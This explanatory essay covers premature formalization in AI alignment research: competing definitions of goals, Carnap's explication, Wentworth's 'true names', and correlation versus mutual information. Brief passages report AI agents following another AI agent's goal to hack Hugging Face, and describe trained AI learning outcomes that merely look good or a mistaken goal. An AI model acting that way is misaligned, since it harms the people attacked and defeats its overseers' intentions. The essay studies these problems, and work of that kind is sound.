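# Premature formalization in AI alignment: when turning ideas into mathematics helps, when it misleads, and what AI assistants change

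## What does it mean to formalize an alignment idea, and when is it too early?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. Researchers often discuss it in informal terms, such as agents, goals, beliefs and systems that resist shutdown, which work well enough in conversation. Formalizing such an idea means replacing it with a mathematical definition or model that researchers can use to prove things. Some researchers think alignment is unlikely to succeed without this step. Others think that people in the field often formalize ideas too early, then spend years studying the definition instead of the idea.

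*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety, describes a thermostat as pursuing a temperature and a chess engine as pursuing checkmate by planning many moves ahead. Both descriptions sound natural, but the paper calls for a definition of *goal* precise enough to measure which goals an AI system has, if any. Several candidate definitions already exist, and they differ on whether thermostats and chess programs have goals.

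### Three readings of "this system has goals"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that one can predict a thing's behaviour mechanically, from its physical make-up, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the second strategy the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation that compares two families of hypotheses. A "device" hypothesis maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" hypothesis consists of a utility function, which scores outcomes, together with the prediction that the system will mostly take the best-scoring actions. Start with even odds between the families, watch the system, and Bayes' rule gives

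P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities of the observed outputs under the agent family and the device family. In the most general version, shorter descriptions start with more weight.

A falling stone counts as a device because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, clearly counts as an agent. It can pick strong moves without looking ahead, and a mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. A chess network of the same kind would presumably also count as an agent.

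Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, also draw on Dennett but define an agent differently, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Likewise, a training process can be an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

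By that reasoning, a frozen chess network has no goals of its own, because it would keep delivering checkmate even if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game. A program that searches through rules stored in a table is harder to classify, since editing the table would change its moves. Whether a chess program has goals therefore depends on how it works and on what one counts as part of it. Orseau and colleagues look only at behaviour. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a purely behavioural test may class a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe and is therefore perfectly suited to stopping the water.

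A third reading measures how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) choose a utility function and, for each level of utility an agent could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it. The system's score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts its behaviour than uniform random guessing does. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The maximum rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Both a thermostat and a chess program can have goals in this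 sense, but a thermostat that can only switch on or off could score at most 0.69 per decision, while a chess program with thirty legal moves could score up to about 3.4.

The graded measure does not determine which utility function to try. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) describes a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be described as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°". If the utility function rewards exactly 20 degrees, the broken thermostat counts as a perfect optimizer, so someone has to decide on other grounds that this choice of function is uninteresting. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. On that view, a high score indicates only that a formal model suits the system.

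All three readings can be good mathematics and still differ in *fit*, which is how well a formal definition matches the informal concept and the part of the world it is meant to describe. No proof inside any of the three systems could establish how well its definition fits.

### Why look for definitions before there are systems to test?

Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and reasoning to make advanced AI safe. The name comes from a 2014 research agenda, the first from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Engineers often build something before they develop the theory behind it. The essay *MIRI's Approach* explains why the institute wanted to develop the theory first.

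Part of the argument is that testing has limits. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. Instead of using capacitors, as a human designer would have, one of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested the algorithm on a virtual board that left out radio waves, they would not have foreseen this. According to the essay, tests remain essential for a search process smarter than people, but the designers also need to understand why the process should produce only acceptable solutions.

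The other part concerns things that nobody could program even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a computer the size of Jupiter has a simple goal, to make as much diamond as possible. If a sealed box gave it a score for diamonds, brute force would work in principle. The computer could treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict the observations, and act on the predictions of the rest. Without the box, it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The essay's point is that nobody knew how to write such a program, which suggests that a concept was missing, not just hardware.

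The precedent is computer chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could play perfectly given enough time, decades before a program beat the world champion. That program, Deep Blue, never computed the full tree of possible games, but its designers needed the ideas of a game tree and of searching back through one. Agent foundations researchers likewise don't expect anyone to run the definitions.

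They do expect *deconfusion*. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), published under Nate Soares's byline, explains this as getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity is infinity" is doing algebra with a confused concept, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about it too. A student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

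Alignment has questions of this kind, such as what it means to reason about the real world. Deep Blue reasons only about a chessboard, and this seems to be part of why nobody needs to fear that it will take over. Reasoning about the real world cannot require the right physics, since ancient humans reasoned well without it. Perhaps it requires a small representation of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that these questions are confused. Deconfusion does not by definition have to end in mathematics, though agent foundations researchers mostly hope that it will. *Deconfusion*, an introductory page about the field, describes them as having strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but not having managed to define them yet.

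In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) places this work in an odd position between science and mathematics. Scientists look for theories that explain observed phenomena, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not reflect anything in reality. Altair wants to understand something real, namely agents, with almost entirely mathematical methods, and does not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. Experiments seem unhelpful at this stage because the powerful agents in question did not exist when Altair wrote, creating them for a test would be too dangerous, and existing models, in Altair's view, did not show the phenomenon. Researchers instead need to understand the information they already have. Altair compares this to the work of Alan Turing, who developed the theory of computation before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

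One reader objected that humans and current AI models are both available to study, and that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either gives little reason to trust it about anything else. The same reader suspected a selection effect, because computation turned out to have a neat formal theory and we hear less about the ideas that did not. Two others corrected the history, pointing out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert and that the use for computers came later. This weakens the analogy but doesn't destroy it, because Turing still had to define the informal notion of a step-by-step procedure.

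Altair replied that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world, and plans to apply the theory once it makes strong claims. This answer is reasonable for work in its first years, but the part about existing models quickly became outdated. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Researchers can now test definitions of a goal on existing systems.

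### Commitment and evidence

Formalization is premature when people commit to a formal definition before they have good reason to think it fits. Trying out a definition early is fine if it stays tentative. Someone might write a definition of "goal" on a whiteboard on the first morning of a project, notice that it counts a broken thermostat as having a goal, and erase it. They have lost an hour, but they have learned that the definition doesn't fit.

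Commitment to a definition begins when other work depends on it. A researcher might prove ten theorems about a definition of goals and present them as theorems about goals themselves, or a company might build a monitoring tool around it. Commitment can also be less obvious. Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) describes a researcher who rushes to an ad hoc definition and makes it the object of study. The definition has some sensible properties, but no argument singles it out from its rivals. A definition can be decades old and still be premature if everyone has built on it without checking it.

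The same formula can be harmless in one setting and premature in another. Orseau and colleagues noticed that under one way of weighting the device hypotheses, everything might look like an agent. They suggested handicapping the agent hypotheses, for example by doubling an exponent. The factor of two looks arbitrary, but it does little harm in an exploratory paper, where every reader can see the patch. Suppose instead that a regulator exempted from inspection any system that failed the adaptation test in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents*. Frozen networks would in general escape inspection, however capable they were. The mathematics would be the same as in the paper, but the regulator would have committed to more than the evidence supports. Kenton and colleagues write that, for detecting goal-directed behaviour, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created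 the system.

### The 2021 exchange

Shimi returned to the subject at the end of August 2021 with a forum post, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, which argues that the field needs both conceptual work and experiments. In it he wrote that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the contrast misleading, because Judea Pearl had removed real confusion by turning the philosophy of cause and effect into mathematics. Shimi answered that even Pearl's theory might not be the last word, since newer work at MIRI questioned some of its assumptions. Formal results also look much more serious than the fuzzy intuitions beneath them, so newcomers conclude that they need advanced mathematics to contribute at all.

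Another commenter defended formal work by arguing that if you have truly understood a concept, writing it down formally should take little further effort, so failure to do so is a warning sign. The commenter conceded that a formalization that captures an idea imperfectly might deserve the name "premature", and that one that does not usefully capture it at all might be "unnecessary". But the commenter argued that productive research will produce plenty of both, because researchers check whether they understand as much as they think they do by producing a formalism.

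Shimi agreed with almost all of this, including the claim that a completely deconfused concept should admit a mathematical model, but had a reservation about concepts that are only partly deconfused. Shimi argued that people clear up a concept for some application, which determines how much precision they need. A programmer needs a formal version to implement the concept, but many other uses do not require one. Alignment researchers have got a good deal of value from ideas such as deception, or the thesis that very different goals lead to similar subgoals, without a finished formalism.

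Much of the dispute goes away if "premature" refers to commitment to a formalism. A rough formalism that somebody writes as a check, and is ready to discard, is not premature however badly it fits. The remaining question is how well the check works. The commenter expected the essence of a deconfused concept to be evident in its formalism. The thermostat gives some reason to doubt this. Orseau and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both started from Dennett and produced definitions that recognizably express the idea of a goal, yet they disagree about a frozen game-playing network. Writing a definition down exposes vagueness, but somebody still has to test it against the cases to find out whether it is the right one.

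### Four levels

A formalized idea exists at four levels: the formal statement, its explanation in words, the intuition behind it, and the world. A mismatch can arise between any two of them.

The first gap concerns *faithfulness*, whether a formal statement means the same as its informal original, which is a narrower question than fit. This gap is the easiest to overlook because authors usually print the formula and the explanation side by side. MacDermott and colleagues explain their measure as the extent to which a system's behaviour is well predicted by the hypothesis that it is optimising a utility function. A reader would not guess from that explanation that a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it. The formula gives them equal scores because perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. The paper discusses this in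 a footnote and offers a correction to the sign. Proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check every step of a formal proof, do not settle whether a statement is faithful, because they work entirely within the first level.

A formula can match a verbal definition exactly even when the definition doesn't match people's intuitions. Kenton and colleagues give a precise mathematical form to a clear phrase, "would adapt if its actions influenced the world in a different way." Yet many people who watch a frozen network win at Go will still feel that it is trying to win. Either the phrase leaves out part of what they meant by a goal, or they should give up that part. When a formal model doesn't match the world, the typical error is an omission, like the radio waves missing from the virtual circuit board. Proofs about the virtual board can be valid and still not hold for the physical one.

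The intuition can also be wrong about the world, and then better mathematics at the other levels will not help. People once felt sure that they could subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. If *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is right, the feeling that a thermostat or a chess program simply has a goal or lacks one is a similar mistake. The answer would depend partly on the observer's choice of model, so researchers seeking the one correct definition would be wrong to look for it only in the system.

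## When does a mathematical definition make an idea clearer?

Philosophers worried about whether a definition fits the original idea long before alignment researchers did. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for a theoretical purpose. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which used to include whales, with one Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. Physicists replaced "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with temperature.

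Carnap set four requirements for the new concept. *Similarity* means that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed. *Exactness* means that it has explicit rules of use. *Fruitfulness* means that it appears in many general laws or theorems. *Simplicity* helps people choose between candidates that do well on the other three. Temperature meets all four requirements. Things that feel warmer mostly have higher temperatures, thermometers supply the rules of use, and a short law connects the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume.

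A definition can be exact and simple but useless. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010), a blog post about mathematics, calls a prime number p "special" if p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. One of those three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3 and there is nothing more to study. *Piscis*, by contrast, departs a long way from what people meant by "fish", but zoologists could state many more generalizations with it.

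Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, read Carnap as caring most about fruitfulness, and argue that exactness matters only so far as it is fruitful. They also find a tension between fruitfulness and similarity, because a formal definition has to resemble the original idea closely enough to be about the same thing, yet it can teach us something new only where the two differ. Their historical example is the idea of a deductive argument in ancient Greece, which became more exact in two steps that each left something out. Debaters in Plato's Academy used analogies and examples as well as strict deductions. Aristotle's definition of a deduction kept only the arguments whose conclusions follow by necessity, and his formal system kept only those with two premises built from sentences like "All A is B".

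Carnap recommended clarifying the informal concept before replacing it, by listing cases where it applies and cases where it doesn't. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think he underrated this step. They point to John Etchemendy's 1990 argument that Alfred Tarski's definition of logical consequence fails to capture the intuitive notion. Etchemendy never made clear what that notion was, and this slowed the debate that followed.

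### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand it, and Strawson thought that giving them a scientific replacement is like giving a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Suppose a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another, and they wonder whether it is really either. The puzzle disappears if they talk about temperature instead, since a thermometer reading doesn't depend on who touches the plate. But they still don't know what was wrong with their reasoning about warmth.

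Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs. When a bacteriologist instead uses a microtome, an instrument that cuts very thin slices, nobody accuses her of dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, thinks this reply fails because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's puzzled person does have a problem about the ordinary concept.

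Maher offers a better reply. Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary sentence is true, and we prove or disprove a formal counterpart instead. In writing the counterpart, we often find that the original sentence was ambiguous. If the formal concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, we have some reason to expect them to match in this one. We can also translate the proof back into ordinary terms and see whether it still convinces us.

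Maher had done this with the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when we find something that is both F and G. For example, finding a black raven would support "all ravens are black". When Maher tried to formalize the claim, he soon saw that whether it holds depends on what else we know, which Nicod had not specified. He proved the formal version false for the case where we know nothing else, and then found that the proof made intuitive sense in ordinary words.

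Strawson could accept most of this. He granted that a formal model can be a great help, but thought the main task was to explain how the formal concepts relate to the ordinary ones. He seems right that the understanding comes from that explanation. Someone who asks whether a chess network wants to win, and is given a theorem about how systems adapt, is in the same position as the person with the textbook until somebody explains what the theorem has to do with wanting. But Strawson understates the value of the formal step, because without Maher's proof there would have been no argument to translate back into ordinary terms.

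Whether a definition changes the subject also depends on the task it is meant for. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, gives the example of the botanical concept of a berry, which includes bananas and aubergines but excludes strawberries. This concept suits botany but not cooking. Brun advises saying in advance which departures from ordinary use are acceptable for the task.

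### Correlation and the secret messages

Carnap's criteria help to judge a definition once people have worked with it for a while. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wants to judge it earlier, and he explains how with an invented story. In the story, the early twentieth-century statistician Karl Pearson proposes the square of the correlation coefficient as a measure of how much information one quantity contains about another. The measure is 0 when the quantities are independent and 1 when they are identical, and it is easy to calculate. Later, engineers at Bell Telephone build a secure communication system for the military and make sure that the signals visible from outside have zero correlation with the secret messages, but the enemy still manages to read them.

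This scenario is hypothetical, but a small example shows that it could happen. Let the leaked signal X take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the secret Y be X squared, so that Y is 4, 1, 1 and 4. The correlation is zero if the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. The average of XY is (−8 − 1 + 1 + 8)/4 = 0, and the average of X is also 0, so the correlation is 0. Yet anyone who sees X can square it to recover the secret.

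The engineers could patch the design by also requiring X², sin Y and a few other functions to be uncorrelated. In the example, checking X² would expose the leak. But each patch rules out only one kind of dependence, and the engineers would have to check every possible function of both signals to be sure the signals were independent.

In the story, Claude Shannon then suggests a different measure, mutual information (which the real Shannon did introduce). It is the number of bits needed on average to communicate Y, minus the number still needed if the receiver already knows X:

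I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

In the example, Y is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so communicating it takes 1 bit, or 0 bits if the recipient already knows X. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information in the secret. Mutual information is zero only when the two quantities are independent.

Wentworth's test is that the reasons for choosing a definition should single out that definition, as a set of equations can single out one solution, an analogy he credits to Adam Shimi. Pearson's correlation formula is chosen because it gives 0 for independent quantities and 1 for identical ones, but so does the formula we get by replacing X and Y with e^X and e^Y. Another of Wentworth's alternatives pairs X² with a different function of Y, and a reader noticed that such mixed versions generally don't give 1 for identical quantities. The e^X version is still enough to show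 that the reasons don't single out Pearson's formula. Since they apply equally to both formulas, they give us no grounds to expect that Pearson's will also have some further property, such as keeping messages secret.

Shannon's reason was the saving in bits, and given a couple of approximations, only one formula fits that reason. If the formula lacks a property we expected, our intuition was wrong, and we should be able to find an everyday example that shows where.

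A definition that fails this test is ad hoc even if, like correlation, it is perfectly rigorous. Wentworth suggests that the infinitesimals of Newton and Leibniz were at first less ad hoc than the limits that later replaced them in calculus, because they matched people's intuitions better. Yet infinitesimals had no rigorous foundation until the 1960s.

It isn't always obvious whether a definition passes. One reader nominated variance, the average squared distance from the mean, as an ad hoc measure of how spread out a set of numbers is, since you could just average the distances without squaring them. Other readers pointed out that when you add up many independent copies of a random quantity, under broad conditions the total approaches a bell curve whose width depends on the variance of the original and on no other measure of spread. So variance is the right measure for studying such totals,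 but someone who only wants to describe how much bus delays vary could just as well average the distances.

The same goes for mutual information. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. Learning whether it is odd or even provides 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. If we guess the number to minimize the average squared error, that error is 8.25 without a hint, 8 with the odd-or-even hint, and 2 with the above-5 hint. Shannon's argument leads to one measure of how many bits a hint saves, and that measure doesn't depend on how close our guesses are.

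Correlation does mislead people in practice, though the Bell story is made up and cannot show how often. *Terence's Stuff* (2012), a statistics column from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, describes checking how quickly the association between pairs of proportions fades as the lag between them grows. In six data sets, Pearson's correlation fell slowly, from about 0.9 at lag 1 to about 0.3 at lag 1,000. With a second method, the association had vanished by a lag of about 100. The correlation at that lag was still 0.7, largely because many points sat near the two corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The scatter plot looked poor. Correlation suggested too much association here, rather than too little as in the Bell story. The analysts had accepted the slow decline because it agreed with published plots, and they had looked at the scatter plot only for lag 1 until the second method gave a different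 result.

### True names and Goodhart's law

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth tells a similar story about electronic equipment that leaks radio signals. The designers ensure zero correlation between the leak and the signals inside, as a proxy for leaking no secrets. This works until a clever adversary looks for patterns that correlation misses and recovers the secrets with fourth-order statistics.

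This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when people optimize a proxy for something they value, it stops being a good proxy. In the usual illustration, a tale about a Soviet nail factory, planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made huge, heavy nails. Counting nails is a sensible way to compare factories that are just trying to make nails.

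Wentworth thinks alignment faces the same problem with far stronger optimization. Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to produce the good ones. Where the labels are wrong, the AI learns to produce things that merely look good. Even if the labels are perfect, it may learn some other goal that happens to agree with them during training, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans use condoms. Either error may do little damage in a weak system under familiar conditions, but a powerful system would search for the outcomes where the proxy and the real aim differ.

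He therefore wants "true names", mathematical formulations that keep working as intended when something optimizes hard against them. Mutual information is his example for secrecy. For alignment, he would like true names for human values, or for a stand-in such as "do what I mean", and for goals and optimizers, so that people could inspect a trained system for unwanted goals. He originally called true names sufficiently "precise" but changed the word to "robust" after a reader objected. The change matters because the formula for correlation is as precise as the formula for mutual information.

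People can succeed without true names. Markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before economists had robust theories of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. Wentworth accepts that alignment could also succeed by luck, but he notes that people repeatedly got both markets and encryption wrong, often disastrously. He expects alignment failures to look fine at first, which would leave less chance to learn from them.

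A candidate definition is more credible if it turns up in many different instances of the concept, which is one reason he recommends working on several applications. Its relations to other well-defined concepts can also support it, as the law that force equals mass times acceleration supports the modern definition of force. His "acid test" is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect.

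### Secrets from whom?

One weakness of mutual information is that it doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. For example, someone could choose a long random number X and put it through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. They could then publish hash(X), keep hash(X + 1) secret, and delete X. The two outputs have high mutual information because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every number until one produced the published hash, add 1, and calculate the secret, but no eavesdropper with a real computer could do this.

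Requiring zero correlation therefore allows real leaks, while requiring zero mutual information rules out designs that are safe in practice. For the Bell engineers, ruling out safe designs is the better error, but the stricter standard is hard to meet. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a random key at least as long as the message. Most everyday encryption uses much shorter keys and relies on the difficulty of the calculation needed to break it, so it would fail Wentworth's standard.

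Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the limit on computing power into the definition. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of the program that minimizes the sum is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second term for the same program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to that observer.

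A pseudorandom generator shows the difference. It stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a truly random string with more than a negligible advantage. Theorists usually use polynomial time to represent feasible computation. The Shannon entropy of the output is only k, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity nearly constant. A time-bounded observer therefore sees a lot of noise and almost nothing to learn, which is how such strings look in practice. The theorem applies to secure generators, whose existence is a standard conjecture in cryptography.

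The same change helps explain the game-playing system AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from simple rules and no human games. In Shannon's theory, a deterministic calculation cannot create information, so it is hard to say where the information in AlphaZero's large network came from. But an observer with limited time can gain information from calculation.

Epiplexity is newer than mutual information and less well established. Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's length, but they say this is still far from what they see in some natural data. They also warn that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure it measures is relevant to a particular task. It would not replace mutual information for the Bell engineers, who need to know what one signal reveals about another. Mutual information also remains a good definition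 for secrets kept from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. But it would be a mistake to use it for every eavesdropper, because the amount of information depends on the observer.

### Can anyone check that it is zero?

A reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody could follow its advice about the radio leak, because no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is zero. If two independent fair coins are tossed three times each and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those three pairs is about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. More tosses would reduce the error but could never establish that the value is exactly zero. The reader added that in physical equipment the true value is never exactly zero anyway.

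Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization and not of approximation. Let u be what we really want and v our proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than a small amount ε for *any* option. Let a be the option that maximizes v, and b the one that maximizes u. Then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

If a proxy is always within ε of the true objective, optimizing it as hard as we like loses at most 2ε of true value. The nail factory went wrong because the number of nails was a good measure of their usefulness only for ordinary nails, and a very poor one for tiny nails.

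The reader still objected that finite samples don't guarantee even an approximately correct estimate of mutual information. Wentworth compared this to the halting problem. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers still design programs that do. The reader answered that programmers can read their programs, whereas we know physical equipment only from a limited number of observations. Another reader pointed out that this overstates the case, using lead shielding as an example. Engineers know enough about lead to build a wall that weakens a signal as much as they need, at least when nobody very clever is trying to get around it.

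A further comment distinguished two kinds of failure. In the first, an adversary finds a new way to exploit a channel that the designers know about. A proof of zero mutual information rules out all such attacks, including those nobody has thought of. In the second, the secret leaks through a channel that the designers never modelled, such as the vibration of the components. The proof does not protect against this, just as a simulation without radio waves would not have predicted Bird and Layzell's radio receiver.

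Wentworth's inequality is correct, and it answers the complaint that a definition has to be exact to be useful. It also shows that a proxy for human values would have to be close to those values for every option a powerful optimizer might find, including options unlike anything people have seen. Nobody yet knows how to check whether a proxy meets that requirement.

### Computation and causation

The best precedent for a true name is probably the definition of computation. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a step-by-step procedure could decide every question in formal logic. They had to define "procedure" to prove that none could. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on a notation for functions, and Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, proposed one based on systems of equations. Alan Turing based his on an imagined machine that reads and writes symbols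 on a tape. Logicians proved that these three different-looking definitions pick out exactly the same functions.

Turing also argued from the informal concept. He described a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can tell apart only finitely many symbols, take in only a few at a glance, and have only finitely many states of mind. His machine does what such a person does. Gödel had not been persuaded by Church's proposal, but he accepted Turing's analysis. In Carnap's terms, Turing had argued that the definition was similar to the informal concept, and the field of theorems built on it showed that it was fruitful.

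When definitions with different starting points agree, that is good evidence that none of them is ad hoc. We don't have such evidence for the definitions of a goal so far, since two that both began from Dennett's ideas disagree about a frozen game-playing network. We do have it for randomness. Finzi and colleagues recount that mathematicians first tried to define a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test. No sequence qualifies, because for any sequence there is a test that excludes only that one. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf required a sequence to pass only the tests that a computer could carry out. His definition turned out to be equivalent to others that look quite different, for example that no gambler could profit from betting on the sequence, or that no program much shorter than an opening stretch of the sequence could produce it. The failed definition did little harm, because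 mathematicians could easily prove that it failed and see what to change.

Agreement doesn't make a definition right for every purpose. Turing's definition counts a procedure as computable even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe, so it is the wrong one for a cryptographer, who needs to know what an adversary can calculate in time to use the result.

The definition of causation has been less settled. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring one. Ordinary probability theory has no notation for the difference between seeing a low reading and producing one. Judea Pearl represented causes as arrows between variables, and an intervention as deleting the arrows into the variable that somebody sets. When we set the needle by hand, we cut its connection with air pressure, so it no longer indicates the weather. With this definition, researchers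 can work out when data about what happened are enough to predict what an action would do.

Pearl's methods start from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, questioned this starting point with a theory called finite factored sets. Suppose we record two bits, X and Y, and find 00 in 1 per cent of cases, 01 in 9 per cent, 10 in 81 per cent and 11 in 9 per cent. The bits are correlated, and with only X and Y on the list, Pearl's methods cannot determine from the data which comes first. But we could also define a third variable, whether the two bits are equal. They are equal 10 per cent of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so this variable is independent of X, though not of Y. Garrabrant's theory covers every variable that we could define from the data, and it implies that X comes before Y unless the independence is a coincidence.

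This was the newer work that Shimi cited to Bensinger. Shimi added that it doesn't discard all of Pearl's work. An epidemiologist who already knows that the variables are smoking, tar and cancer may never need it. It matters more to anyone who wants a theory of how an agent comes to divide the world into variables.

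## Why do researchers keep a formal model that fits badly?

Lock-in is when people keep a badly fitting definition because they have built a lot on it. It happens only if somebody starts building on the definition before anyone has checked the fit, and later users find it easier to keep than to change. Adam Shimi's 2021 post on the traps of formalization is mostly about the first condition, and its main example is Shimi's own work.

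### Four numbers for every goal

Shimi wanted to describe how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards a goal, meaning a set of states to reach in each environment. For each candidate goal, his formulas give four numbers: how complex the goal is, how reliably the system reaches it (with a correction for goals that random behaviour would reach anyway), how quickly the system reaches it compared with the best possible policy, and how well the goal explains the system's individual actions. He first published nearly the same formulas as a definition of goal-directedness, then reissued them as "sufficient statistics". A sufficient statistic summarises data without losing anything relevant to a particular question. For example, the number of heads in a series of tosses is a sufficient statistic for a coin's bias, because the order of the heads and tails adds no information about the bias.

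John Wentworth objected that Shimi gave no argument for why nothing else about a system could matter. He also criticized the formula for the fourth number. At each step, it subtracts the value of the action the system took from the value of the best action, then divides by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system takes one worth 8, the deviation is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. Adding 90 to every value leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers the deviation to (100 − 98)/100 = 0.02. Wentworth warned Shimi not to focus on repairing this one formula, since the real problem was that Shimi had chosen formulas because they looked reasonable.

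Shimi first replied that claiming sufficiency was still useful because it gave people concrete questions to investigate. After a private conversation, he agreed with Wentworth and began looking for arguments that would leave only one possible formula. Wentworth's story about correlation and the secret messages came out of the same exchange. Shimi had committed too early, but this was not lock-in, because little depended on the formulas yet and one critic was enough to change his mind.

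### Relief and attachment

Shimi calls the impulse behind such mistakes "obsessive formalization". He had trained in theoretical computer science, where a proof settles a question. His informal arguments about alignment kept failing when a colleague found a weak step or disputed the meaning of a term, which left him with nothing to show for the work. Equations felt more like real research. He writes that the relief of being formal again makes it easy not to check properly whether the definition fits the concept.

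This is one researcher's report about his own mind, so it makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how common it is. The mathematician Jack Schwartz described a similar effect on readers in *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science* (1962), where he wrote that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad". By "uniform" he meant formulas and theorems. He also thought that the work of applying a theorem fixes a theory's point of view in people's minds, so they overlook whatever the theory has no variable for.

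Schwartz's most detailed example is why a gas in a sealed box settles to a steady pressure. By the Birkhoff ergodic theorem, if the gas meets a certain condition, its pressure, averaged over longer and longer times, approaches one fixed value. This value is the same for every starting arrangement of the molecules except a set with zero volume in the space of all arrangements. Many people believed that this theorem must be central to the explanation, and a textbook he had co-written said so too.

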